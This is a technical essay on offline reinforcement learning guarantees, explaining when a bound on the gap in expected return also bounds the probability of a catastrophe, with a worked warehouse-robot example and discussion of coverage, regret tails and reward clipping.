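# Converting a Gap in Expected Return into a Bound on the Probability of Catastrophe

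## Expected return, the suboptimality gap and what pessimistic offline learning guarantees

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible. Examples include a robot that moves goods, a program that plays Go and a system that recommends the next step in a course of treatment. The field's theoretical guarantees are about averages. A typical theorem bounds how far the average reward of a learned way of acting can fall below that of some other way of acting.

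Someone deciding whether to deploy a learned policy often cares about how frequently a rare catastrophe will occur, rather than about expected return. If the suboptimality gap in expected return is at most ε, and every catastrophe lowers the return by a known amount L, then catastrophes can apparently occur in at most a fraction ε/L of runs. Checking this rule requires stating exactly what the guarantee bounds and under which assumptions.

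### Episodes, policies and returns

A warehouse robot, for example, might fetch goods in episodes of H steps each. At every step the robot is in some state (its position, its load, where people are standing), takes an action such as driving on or waiting, receives a numerical reward, and moves to the next state. The same action in the same state may, by chance, lead to a different reward or next state. The usual model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities of the next reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action.

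A policy π assigns to each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. The return of an episode is the total reward collected in it. Some authors discount rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t for some γ below 1, but returns here are undiscounted unless stated otherwise.

The return varies from episode to episode even under a fixed policy, so the theory uses the expected return, which is the average over very many episodes. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, write V^π(x) for the expected return of policy π when the episode begins in state x. The start-state distribution gives the probability that an episode begins in each state. Averaging V^π(x) over that distribution gives a single number for the whole policy, which Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, write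 as J(π).

A guarantee then compares two policies. One is the learned policy, π̂. The other is the comparator policy, π_c, and the guarantee has the form

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ ε.

The number ε is the suboptimality gap. It is an upper bound, so the true difference in expected return may be smaller, and is negative if the learned policy does better than the comparator. In many theorems the comparator is the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return, but the definition doesn't require the comparator to be optimal or safe.

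Because learning uses random data, such a bound can hold only with some stated confidence. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard form, in which the learned policy is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ after a specified number of episodes. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where δ measures the "probably" and ε the "approximately".

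### Why rarely recorded actions look too good

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner works from a fixed dataset and cannot test actions for itself. This suits tasks where experiments are dangerous or expensive. Hospital records and logs of human driving are the usual examples of such datasets, and the records of a warehouse's existing robots would be another. Jin and colleagues assume little about the data. The K recorded episodes must come from the same environment in which the learned policy will run, but whoever collected them may have chosen actions by any method and may have changed methods during collection.

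Picking the action with the highest reward estimated from the data fails because the estimates are noisy. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has one state and one step. The average reward recorded for an action scatters around the true mean, and the scatter shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records for that action.

Suppose, for example, that one action has a true mean of 0.5 and 10,000 records, while a hundred other actions each have a true mean of 0 and a single record. The noise in a single reward has a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the good action will be close to 0.5, but the highest of the hundred single records is about 2.5 on average, and the chance that all hundred fall below 0.5 is negligible. The method therefore picks a worthless action practically every time, even though the dataset contains 10,000 records supporting a better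 one.

Each individual estimate here is unbiased, but selecting among them creates a problem because the same dataset determines both the errors and the choice, which favors actions whose values are overestimated. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. It gets worse with many steps, because a dataset is less likely to contain enough records of every action in every state. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) describes how an agent can then abandon a good policy that the data cover for actions with hardly any data.

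The remedy is pessimism, which means valuing each action by a lower confidence bound: the estimate minus a penalty that is larger when there are fewer records. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) analyses this rule for one-step problems and for full decision processes. In the example, a penalty of 4/√N subtracts 0.04 from the estimate for the well-recorded action and 4 from each of the other hundred. One of the hundred would now be chosen only if its record happened to be about 4.5 or higher, which occurs in fewer than one dataset in two thousand.

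A short proof that the rule works, along lines that Jiang and Xie set out, assumes that every estimate lies within its penalty of the true mean. The chosen action's true mean is then at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of any comparator action because the rule picked the highest. The comparator's lower bound is at most twice its penalty below its true mean, because the estimate may be too low by up to the penalty and the rule then subtracts the penalty. So the loss relative to the comparator is at most twice the comparator's own penalty, here 0.08, regardless of the penalties on all the other actions.

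### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend the idea to many steps with an algorithm they call pessimistic value iteration. It works backwards from the last step of the episode to the first. At each step h, it does the following for every state x and action a.

1. Estimate. From the data, predict the reward of taking a in x plus the value of the state that follows, using the values already computed for step h + 1.
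2. Penalise. Subtract an uncertainty penalty Γₕ(x, a).
3. Truncate. Cut the result off at 0 from below and at H − h + 1 from above. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step in this setting, so no true value can fall outside that range.
4. Act greedily. In each state, let the policy take the action with the highest resulting score, and record that score as the state's value for use at step h − 1.

The penalty has to meet one condition. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the estimate in the first step must lie within Γₕ(x, a) of the correct figure for all states, actions and steps at once. Whenever that holds, the learned policy satisfies

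V^π∗(x) − V^π̂(x) ≤ 2 · Σₕ E_π∗[ Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) | s₁ = x ],

where π∗ is the optimal policy and the expectation runs over the states sₕ and actions aₕ that π∗ would pass through, starting from x. In words: the gap from a given start state is at most twice the penalties summed along the optimal policy's path.

The proof repeats the one-step argument. Because each score is never too high, the value the algorithm computes for the start state never exceeds its policy's true value. Each step along the optimal policy's path lowers the computed value by at most twice the penalty at that step. The gap between the true values of the optimal and learned policies is therefore at most the sum of these doubled penalties. Penalties off the optimal path do not enter the bound, so poor data coverage there does not affect it.

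The confidence 1 − ξ concerns the draw of the dataset, not the risk in an episode.

### The bound for linear models

To get a number out of the theorem one needs a concrete penalty. In the simplest case, with a modest number of states and actions, the penalty is roughly a constant divided by the square root of how often the dataset contains that action in that state, as Che explains. For large problems Jin and colleagues turn to linear models. There a known function φ describes each state–action pair by d numbers, its features, and both the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state are linear in those features. The estimate comes from a regression, and the penalty is

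Γₕ(x, a) = β · √( φ(x, a)ᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ(x, a) ).

The matrix Λₕ is the sum of φφᵀ over all recorded pairs at step h, plus the identity matrix. The square root is small when the data contain many pairs whose features point in the same direction as φ(x, a), and large when they contain few. Up to a logarithmic factor, β is a constant times dH.

If the data cover the optimal policy well enough, the gap is at most of the order

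d^(3/2) · H² / √K

from every start state, again up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. It is easy to see where the powers come from. The factor β contributes dH. Summing over the steps of the episode contributes another H. The average square root at each step is of order √(d/K), and the product of the three is the bound. If the optimal policy's features occupy only a few directions, the last term loses its √d and the bound improves to order dH²/√K.

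"Well enough" means that, in every direction of feature space, the K recorded episodes contain at least a fixed fraction of the information that K episodes under the optimal policy would have contained. This must hold for all start states and steps, and the fraction must not shrink as K grows. A learner who does not know the optimal policy cannot check this directly.

Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the summed square roots by more than a constant factor in the worst case, so only the factor β could still be reduced. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022) put the original bound at about √d · H times the known lower limit. Their algorithms remove this factor, up to logarithms, but require data that explore every feature direction, not just those the optimal policy uses.

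### Coverage and the choice of comparator

Coverage is how well a dataset represents the states and actions that a policy would visit. A common measure is the largest ratio, over all state–action pairs, of how often the policy would visit the pair to how often the pair occurs in the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues write C∗ for this ratio when the policy is the optimal one. Data recorded under the optimal policy give C∗ = 1. If the policy always makes a certain turn at a certain step, and only a tenth of the recorded episodes contain that turn, the ratio is at least 10. If none contain it, the ratio is infinite, and Steier notes that no method can then reliably improve a policy without further assumptions.

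Jiang and Xie's survey shows how theorists now state such results. With discounted returns and n recorded transitions, the guarantee reads, up to a constant,

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C · log(|F| |Π| / δ) / n ).

V_max is the largest possible return, and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and candidate policies the algorithm searches. The important term is C, which is the worst coverage ratio over all candidate policies if the method uses its plain estimates, but only the comparator's coverage ratio if the method is pessimistic.

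The difference can be very large. Jiang and Xie describe a tree-shaped decision process in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions and 20 steps, the worst ratio over all policies exceeds a million for any dataset, while the ratio for one well-recorded route may be close to 1. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) draws the same contrast for problems with a single decision, where the bound for the greedy policy depends on coverage of all policies and the bound for the pessimistic policy depends on coverage of the optimal one. A practical drawback of its pessimistic algorithm is that it requires the size of the estimation error and the coverage of every policy it considers.

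In Jiang and Xie's formulation, π_c can be any candidate policy that the data cover. They restate pessimistic value iteration for such a comparator, with the penalties summed along its path, and Che does the same for linear models. The argument above still holds because it never assumed that π∗ was optimal. This is useful in the warehouse, where the logs may contain few examples of the fastest conceivable way to work and thousands of a careful one. A bound relative to the careful policy may then be tight even though one relative to the fastest would be worthless.

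Good coverage alone is not enough. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, construct problems in which the coverage ratio of the optimal policy is at most 2 and the learner has only four candidate value functions, including the true one. The candidates also satisfy Bellman completeness, a standard requirement that applying the backward step of value iteration to any candidate gives another candidate. Even so, the amount of data that any algorithm needs can grow with the number of states. The linear model avoids this problem because it assumes much more about how the environment behaves.

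That assumption is questionable in practice. Steier warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary features from a deep neural network can produce misleading confidence. Jiang and Xie report that practitioners commonly compute the penalty from a network's last layer, and that doing so breaks the theoretical guarantee. Anyone given a figure for ε should therefore ask which theorem it came from and whether the theorem's model fits the problem.

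### The robot's figures

For the warehouse robot, suppose that all of this has gone well and the guarantee holds. The robot earns a task return S between 0 and 10 in each episode, for the goods it delivers. A collision with a person is the catastrophe. It subtracts L = 100 from the return, once, and does not end the episode, so the robot can go on to collect the rest of its task return. The return is thus S in an episode without a collision and S − 100 in an episode with one. (These rewards do not lie between 0 and 1 per step, so applying the theorem of Jin and colleagues means shifting and rescaling them first.)

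The comparator is the policy with the highest expected return among those that never collide with anyone. Its expected return is 8 per episode. The learned policy's gap to the comparator is at most ε = 0.5, so its expected return is at least 7.5.

Now let p be the probability that an episode under the learned policy includes a collision. Collisions cost the robot 100p per episode on average. The whole shortfall is at most 0.5, and it is tempting to reason that the part due to collisions cannot be larger than the whole. That gives 100p ≤ 0.5, or

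p ≤ 0.5/100 = 0.5%,

at most one episode in 200. The guarantee itself, however, bounds only a difference between two expected returns, and the learned policy's expected return mixes what it earns from deliveries with what it loses in collisions. Does a bound on the difference really limit the collisions?

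## When a gap of ε does bound the probability of catastrophe

It does under three conditions, which follow from writing task return and catastrophe losses as separate terms.

### An identity for the probability of catastrophe

Write S̄(π) for the expected task return of policy π, and p(π) for the probability that an episode under π includes a catastrophe. If a catastrophe costs exactly L, and an episode pays that cost at most once, then

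J(π) = S̄(π) − L · p(π).

The probability p(π) is also an expected return, for a different reward. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define risk as the probability of entering an error state. They assign a cost of 1 to every episode that ends in an error state and 0 to every other episode. Because the cost is always 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that it is 1, which is the risk.

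They keep this cost separate from the ordinary reward because expected return alone doesn't determine how likely a policy is to enter an error state. This is true even if the designer attaches a large negative reward to error states, which an optimal policy will then generally avoid. A robot with an expected return of 7.5 might earn 7.5 from deliveries and never collide, or earn 8.5 from deliveries and collide in 1% of its episodes.

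Comparing two policies gives more information. Subtracting the equation for the learned policy from the equation for the comparator gives

J(π_c) − J(π̂) = S̄(π_c) − S̄(π̂) + L · (p(π̂) − p(π_c)),

and solving for the learned policy's probability of catastrophe gives

p(π̂) = p(π_c) + [ (J(π_c) − J(π̂)) + (S̄(π̂) − S̄(π_c)) ] / L.

The learned policy's probability of catastrophe exactly equals the comparator's plus two terms, the actual gap and the learned policy's extra task return, each divided by L. Learning theory guarantees that the actual gap is at most ε, but this guarantee doesn't limit the comparator's probability of catastrophe or the extra task return.

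### The three conditions

The simple rule, p(π̂) ≤ ε/L, therefore holds when

- the comparator never causes a catastrophe,
- the learned policy earns no more task return, on average, than the comparator, and
- every catastrophe costs at least L.

The last condition allows catastrophes to vary in severity, provided each lowers the return by at least L. The learned policy's expected loss from catastrophes is then at least L · p(π̂). If the comparator has no catastrophes, this expected loss equals the actual gap plus any task return the learned policy earns beyond the comparator's. That sum is at most ε if the other two conditions hold. The argument fails if a catastrophe can lower the return by less than L. If some collisions lowered the robot's return by only 20, a gap of 0.5 would allow such collisions in 2.5% of episodes.

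Three possible learned policies for the warehouse robot show why the condition on task return is needed. Each has an expected return 0.5 below the comparator's 8, a gap the guarantee permits.

| Learned policy | Expected task return | Collision probability | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than the comparator, never collides | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| As productive as the comparator | 8 | 0.5% | 7.5 |
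| Cuts corners to deliver more | 8.5 | 1% | 7.5 |

The corner-cutting robot collides twice as often as the simple rule allows. Its extra deliveries are worth 0.5 per episode, which offsets the return it loses by colliding in another 0.5% of episodes. How much a policy can earn in this way, called the price of safety, depends on the environment.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because a shortfall in one term can offset an excess in another. For example, if the comparator collided in 0.1% of episodes and the learned policy earned 0.1 less task return than the comparator, the two would cancel and the simple rule would still hold.

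An optimal comparator may well fail the first condition. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes a chain of four states in which the unsafe state is closer to the start than the goal is. Each ordinary move carries a penalty of 1. When every action works as intended and the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the optimal policy enters it every time. The optimal policy goes to the goal instead only when that penalty is above 2. With a penalty of 1, a learned policy could have a gap of zero and a catastrophe in every episode. The first term of the identity accounts for this, since p(π_c) is then 1.

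### A second derivation, from Markov's inequality

Many people reach the simple rule another way, by looking at single episodes. Let G be the return of one episode under the learned policy, and let D = J(π_c) − G be that episode's shortfall. The average of D over episodes equals the actual gap, which is at most ε.

By Markov's inequality, if a quantity D is never negative and averages at most ε, then D reaches L or more with probability at most ε/L. The proof uses a second quantity that equals L when D ≥ L and 0 otherwise. This quantity never exceeds D, so its average, which is L times the probability that D ≥ L, is at most ε. If D is the shortfall in an episode, and every episode with a catastrophe has a shortfall of at least L, then the probability of catastrophe is at most ε/L.

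*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical study of language models that improve by their own judgments, contains a sound argument of this type. Its comparator always gives the best answer to a prompt. No answer scores higher than the best one, so no shortfall can be negative, and any other answer lowers the score by at least some margin m. The average probability of giving another answer is therefore at most the gap divided by m. By Markov's inequality, the share of prompts on which the model gives the best answer with probability 90% or less is at most the gap divided by 0.1 · m.

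The warehouse robot has no such protection, because an episode can go better than the comparator's average. Suppose that cutting corners saves enough time for an additional delivery, worth 2, in a quarter of all episodes. The task return is then 10 in those lucky episodes and 8 in the others, for an average of 8.5. Collisions happen in 1% of episodes, whether or not there is an additional delivery. The average shortfall has two parts:

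- the lucky deliveries contribute −2 · 0.25 = −0.5,
- the collisions contribute 100 · 0.01 = +1.

They add up to 0.5, the figure in the guarantee. Applying Markov's inequality to this average would give the conclusion that at most 0.5% of episodes include a collision, but the true figure is 1%. The proof fails because it assumes D is never negative, and D is −2 in a lucky episode without a collision.

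The Markov derivation thus needs the condition to hold in every episode, whereas the identity needs it only on average. If the robot's task return were 10 in half of its episodes and 6 in the other half, the average would be 8. The identity would still give p ≤ 0.5%, but the Markov argument would not apply, because the shortfall would be negative in half of the episodes without a collision. Measuring the shortfall from 10, the highest possible task return, would make it non-negative again, but its average could then be as high as 2.5, which would weaken the bound to 2.5%.

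Researchers who study bandits have a neater way to remove luck from the shortfall. A multi-armed bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with a single state. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward whose distribution it doesn't know in advance. Regret is the total shortfall compared with always playing the best arm. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) distinguishes two versions. Empirical regret uses the rewards the learner received, so a lucky run can make it negative. Pseudo-regret adds up, round by round, the difference between the best arm's mean reward and the chosen arm's mean reward, which is never negative. The two have the same expectation because the noise averages to zero. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal, 2026) describes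 pseudo-regret as separating the loss due to the choice of arms from reward noise.

### Counting catastrophic actions

The same idea works for decisions over many steps. Let V∗ₕ(s) be the expected reward still to come when the robot is in state s at step h and acts optimally from then on. Let Q∗ₕ(s, a) be the same expectation if it takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. The difference V∗ₕ(s) − Q∗ₕ(s, a) is the expected reward the robot loses by taking action a. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. Papers on regret, such as *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025), call this difference a suboptimality gap too, but it applies to one action in one state rather than to a whole policy, as ε does.

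The performance difference lemma connects the two. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for discounted returns, and Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives the form for episodes of H steps. For any two policies, the difference in expected return is a sum over steps. The first policy determines which states and actions occur, and the second policy's values determine what each action gains or loses. With the learned policy in the first role and the optimal policy in the second, the lemma becomes

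J(π∗) − J(π̂) = Σₕ E_π̂[ V∗ₕ(sₕ) − Q∗ₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ].

The gap to an optimal policy is the expected total of the value lost at each action.

The proof starts from the definition of Q∗ₕ(sₕ, aₕ) as the expected reward at step h plus the expected value of V∗ₕ₊₁ at the next state. When we add up the losses over all steps, the optimal value of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the gap, which is the optimal value of the start state minus the total expected reward of the learned policy.

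Now call an action catastrophic if it loses at least L. Every term in the sum is non-negative, so L times the number of catastrophic actions in an episode is at most the total value lost in that episode. Taking expectations gives

expected number of catastrophic actions per episode ≤ ε/L.

The probability of at least one such action is no larger than the expected number, so ε/L also bounds that probability. This is Markov's argument again, applied to a shortfall that is never negative, whatever the random outcomes. It requires no assumption about the safety of the optimal policy or the learned policy's task return.

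The comparator does have to be optimal, however. Measured against any other comparator, some actions are improvements, and their negative terms can hide large losses elsewhere in the sum. If some riskier policy has a higher expected return than the robot's collision-free comparator, the difference must be added to ε before the result applies. If no policy does better, the robot takes at most 0.005 catastrophic actions per episode, or one in 200 episodes. (With discounting, losses late in an episode would count for less.)

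Using long-run values matters when damage is permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Some definitions of regret compare the learner with a reference policy only in the states the learner reaches. Once the learner is in the bad state, all its actions are equally good, so it incurs no further regret under such a definition. The performance difference lemma also compares actions in the states the learner reaches, but the loss it assigns to the action that led to the bad state includes all the future reward forfeited.

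The sum contains only actions the learned policy takes. A policy can have the best possible expected return and still prescribe terrible actions in states it never visits, as *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs* (2021) points out.

A limit on catastrophic actions is weaker than a limit on catastrophes, for two reasons. One is that some disasters can follow even the best action. For example, in another warehouse, people might sometimes step out from behind a shelf when every available action carries some risk of hitting them. If the optimal policy there collides with someone in 0.2% of episodes, a learned policy that copies it exactly will too, even though none of its actions loses any value and so none counts as catastrophic.

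The other reason is that a disaster can result from many small risks. Suppose the corner-cutting robot passes close to people ten times per episode, with a 0.1% chance of a collision each time. Each close pass loses 0.1 in expected return from collisions and gains an average of 0.05 from extra deliveries, so the net loss is 0.05, far less than 100. The ten passes together lose 0.5, the most the guarantee allows, and the robot collides in about 1% of episodes without ever taking a catastrophic action.

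Lowering the threshold helps a little, because for any threshold x, the expected number of actions that lose at least x is at most ε/x. An action that raises the collision probability by ten percentage points and brings no extra deliveries loses 10, so the robot takes at most 0.05 such actions per episode on average. An action that raises it by 0.1 percentage points, again with no extra deliveries, loses 0.1, so the limit is five per episode. Five such actions would add about 0.5 percentage points to the collision probability, so risks without a reward stay within the simple rule. The close passes exceed it only because they also bring extra deliveries, which offset part of the expected loss from collisions.

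### Whether the bound is loose

Without further information, no bound smaller than the ε/L given by Markov's inequality is valid. For example, a new policy could match the comparator except at one point on the route where a person is within reach. There, it drives into the person with probability 0.5% and otherwise continues as before. If the robot still completes its deliveries after a collision and earns the same task return of 8, its expected return is 8 − 0.005 · 100 = 7.5. The gap is exactly 0.5 and the collision probability is exactly 0.5%. The same construction works for any ε up to L.

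Research on bandits offers evidence that ordinary learning algorithms can come close to Markov's limit without anyone intending it. If an algorithm learns reliably in every problem of a given class, its expected regret over T rounds must grow at least in proportion to log T, with a known constant. Algorithms that achieve this constant are called optimised. If the expected regret is about log T, Markov's inequality allows the algorithm to play a bad arm for a fixed share of all rounds, and so incur regret proportional to T, with probability of order log T / T.

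Fan and Glynn (2024), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that the probability of large regret under optimised algorithms is nearly as high as Markov's inequality allows. For many kinds of reward, including Gaussian ones, the probability that regret exceeds x is roughly 1/x, for x from a small power of T up to a fixed fraction of T. "Roughly" means that the logarithms of the two quantities agree in the limit, so the quantities may still differ by factors such as log T. Suppose two arms have Gaussian rewards with variance 1 and means that differ by 1. Over a million rounds, the expected regret of an optimised algorithm is about 2 · ln(10⁶), or 28. By Markov's inequality, regret can exceed 100,000 in at most about 0.03% of runs, while 1/x is 0.001%. If regret had the thin tails of a normal distribution, a value thousands of times its average would practically never occur.

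In such runs, the best arm happens to give low rewards the first few times, so the algorithm classes it as inferior and rarely tries it again. An optimised algorithm plays an apparently inferior arm only about log T times in T rounds, so about log T unusually low rewards are enough to sustain the mistake for the whole run. The probability of that many low rewards shrinks exponentially in log T, which makes it a power of 1/T. Overrating a bad arm for the whole run would require unusually high rewards in a fixed share of all T rounds, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially in T. Fan and Glynn confirm that in runs with very large regret, the inferior arms' average rewards look normal.

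They find the exponent by supposing that the best arm's mean is not μ₁ but some μ̃ below the second arm's mean μ₂. In that hypothetical problem, the algorithm plays the first arm about log T / d(μ̃, μ₂) times, where d measures how quickly samples from an arm with the first mean rule out the second. Each of those plays makes the data less plausible under the true mean, at a rate of d(μ̃, μ₁). The true problem therefore produces such data with probability about T^(−d(μ̃, μ₁)/d(μ̃, μ₂)). For Gaussian rewards, the ratio is (μ̃ − μ₁)²/(μ̃ − μ₂)², which approaches 1 as μ̃ becomes very low, so the probability approaches about 1/T.

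Some rewards give thinner tails. If each arm gives a reward of either 0 or 1, the smallest possible ratio is ln(1 − μ₁)/ln(1 − μ₂). For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 this is about 1.32, so the probability of a regret above x falls roughly like x^(−1.32). That tail is still heavy, and the exponent approaches 1 as the two arms become more alike. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) shows that the condition behind the exact 1/x tail fails for the class of all rewards within a fixed range. It also proves that the corresponding exponent is exact for rewards that can take only a known, finite set of values.

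The problem also affects algorithms that don't achieve the best constant. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design for Online Learning* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) showed that if a bandit algorithm's expected regret grows only like log T in every fixed problem, then in some problem its regret is proportional to T with a probability that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/T. The result covers several standard methods, including upper confidence bounds, successive elimination and Thompson sampling.

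More exploration makes large regret rarer. Fan and Glynn show that when the reward model is correct, exploring 1 + b times as much makes the probability that regret exceeds x fall about as fast as 1/x^(1+b), or faster, instead of 1/x. Simchi-Levi and colleagues enlarge the bonus for rarely played arms by a factor of √(T/n), where n is the number of plays so far. The probability of regret proportional to T then falls exponentially in √T. But their algorithm explores for about the first √T rounds even when one arm is obviously better, so its expected regret in easy problems is much higher than log T. Gupta and colleagues force every arm to be tried slightly more often than log T times. Large regret then becomes rarer than any power of 1/x, and expected regret grows only slightly faster than log T.

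*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) finds a similar trade-off for decisions over several steps. Larger exploration bonuses tighten its bound on the probability of very large regret but loosen its bound on expected regret. Both are upper bounds, so they do not establish that standard algorithms for such problems have heavy tails.

All these probabilities are over learning runs. In an unlucky run, regret builds up from many small losses after a bad start. But ε/L concerns episodes under one fixed policy, where a single event reduces the return by L. The bandit results therefore do not imply that a trained warehouse robot will collide in 0.5% of its episodes, but they do show that good average performance is no reason to expect large losses to be much rarer than Markov's inequality permits.

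Some guarantees bound the gap only on average over learning runs, rather than for the learned policy with confidence 1 − δ. An average collision probability of 0.5% could then mean that 199 out of 200 trained robots never collide and the remaining one collides in every episode.

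## Finding what a catastrophe costs in the reward that the guarantee uses

The simple rule divides ε by L, so overestimating L by a factor of ten makes the bound ten times too small. Since ε is a difference in expected return, L must come from the same reward function used in the theorem. L is the amount by which a catastrophe lowers the return under that function, however much harm the catastrophe does in the world.

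Once ε reaches L, the bound reaches 100% and no longer rules out even a robot that hits someone in every episode. With a gap of 0.5 and a collision penalty of 100, the warehouse robot seems far from that point, but training software and standard theorems often shrink the penalty. To isolate this effect, we assume that the other two conditions hold: the comparator never collides, and the learned policy earns no more task return than the comparator.

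### Clipping and small penalties

Suppose the training software clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1. The designer's penalty of 100 for a collision then becomes 1. If the guarantee applies to the clipped reward and the gap is 0.5, the simple rule gives an upper bound of 0.5/1 = 50% on the probability of a collision in each episode.

Clipping became common through DQN, a program that learned to play many Atari games with the same settings. Scores differ enormously between games, so DQN clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, 2016). A ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, worth up to 1,600 points, counted as 1. The program therefore maximised how often it scored instead of how much, which sometimes led to qualitatively different play. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping makes some games, such as Bowling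 and Skiing, impossible to solve.

Some other ways of handling large rewards don't change the ratio ε/L. Pop-Art, which van Hasselt and colleagues propose, shifts and rescales the values that the network learns to predict. This linear change is reversible, and dividing ε and L by the same number doesn't alter the bound. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method that later displaced Pop-Art in Atari programs. The method keeps the raw rewards but passes the learned values through a squashing function. The full penalty remains in the reward, but a difference between two squashed values is not a difference in expected return, so it cannot serve as ε.

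A software library can also clip rewards by default without the user noticing. In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*, the reward normaliser divides each reward by a running standard deviation of discounted returns, then clips the result at ±10. If that standard deviation were 2, the robot's collision penalty would be scaled to 50 and then clipped to 10. The clipped penalty is equivalent to 20 in the original units, so a gap of 0.5 in those units would give a bound of 2.5% on the probability of collision instead of 0.5%. The running standard deviation also changes during training, whereas the theorems assume one fixed reward function.

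People clip rewards because large, rare penalties disrupt training. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, note that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to rare, extreme returns, such as those a collision penalty produces. The same concern applies to language models. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends subtracting a reference response's score from the response's score and passing the difference through a sigmoid, a function with values between 0 and 1, partly to stabilise training. A response as good as the reference then earns 0.5, and even the worst response earns less than 0.5 below that, so a guarantee that allows a gap of 0.5 in expected reward would not rule out a policy that always produces the worst response.

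Many designers choose a small penalty from the start. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm loses 0.2 for each step it spends inside a pillar, while progress towards the goal has a weight of 1.0. The multi-agent controller in *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026) has a collision term of −3 with a weight of only 0.05, because larger weights made training unstable, so the penalty is 0.15. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give simulated cars 0.25 for each waypoint and subtract C · (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, with C drawn at random between 0 and 1. A car with C = 0.1 that crashes at 10 metres per second loses 0.2, less than it gains for a waypoint, and it can keep driving afterwards.

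Researchers set these penalties to make learning work, so the penalties are not estimates of harm. *Trajectory First* (2025) explains that a robot learns to be unsafe if the penalty is too low and avoids all contact if it is too high. In its button-pressing task, an existing method trained with much higher collision penalties produced policies that never touched the button. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked researchers how they had designed their rewards for driving. All eight teams that replied had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the program learned a satisfactory policy.

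### Rewards between 0 and 1

The theorem of Jin and colleagues requires every reward to lie between 0 and 1, so a catastrophe cannot be penalized with a negative reward. It can lower the return only by the reward that the robot would otherwise have collected, which is at most H − h + 1 at step h of an episode with H steps.

With H = 100 and ε = 0.5, a disaster at the first step reduces the return by at most 100, so the simple rule allows it in at most 0.5/100 = 0.5% of episodes. A disaster at step 91 reduces the return by at most 10, which gives a bound of 5%, and one at the last step reduces it by at most 1, which gives 50%. These are the lowest possible bounds, since they assume that the robot would otherwise have earned the maximum reward at every remaining step. If it normally earned 0.2 per step, a disaster at the first step would reduce the return by 20, and the bound would be 2.5%.

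A designer can keep an explicit penalty by rescaling the reward, but must then measure the penalty and the gap on the same scale. Suppose the robot's reward in a single step ranges from −100 for a collision to 2 for a delivery. Adding 100 and dividing by 102 brings it into the required range, and a collision now lowers the reward by 100/102, or 0.98. If the theorem gives a gap of 0.5 for the rescaled reward, the correct bound is 0.5/0.98 = 51%. Dividing 0.5 by the original penalty of 100 gives 0.5%, which is too small by a factor of 102. To justify 0.5%, the rescaled gap would have to be about 0.005, which requires far more data. Adding a constant to every reward also requires all episodes to have the same number of steps, because otherwise the robot can collect more reward just by prolonging them.

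Other theorems instead assume that the total reward of an episode is at most 1. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this the more natural assumption when rewards are sparse. A disaster can then reduce the total reward by at most 1, whenever it happens. If the robot's only reward is 1 for completing the job at the end, a disaster that prevents completion reduces the total by the full 1 at any step, so the bound now covers late disasters too.

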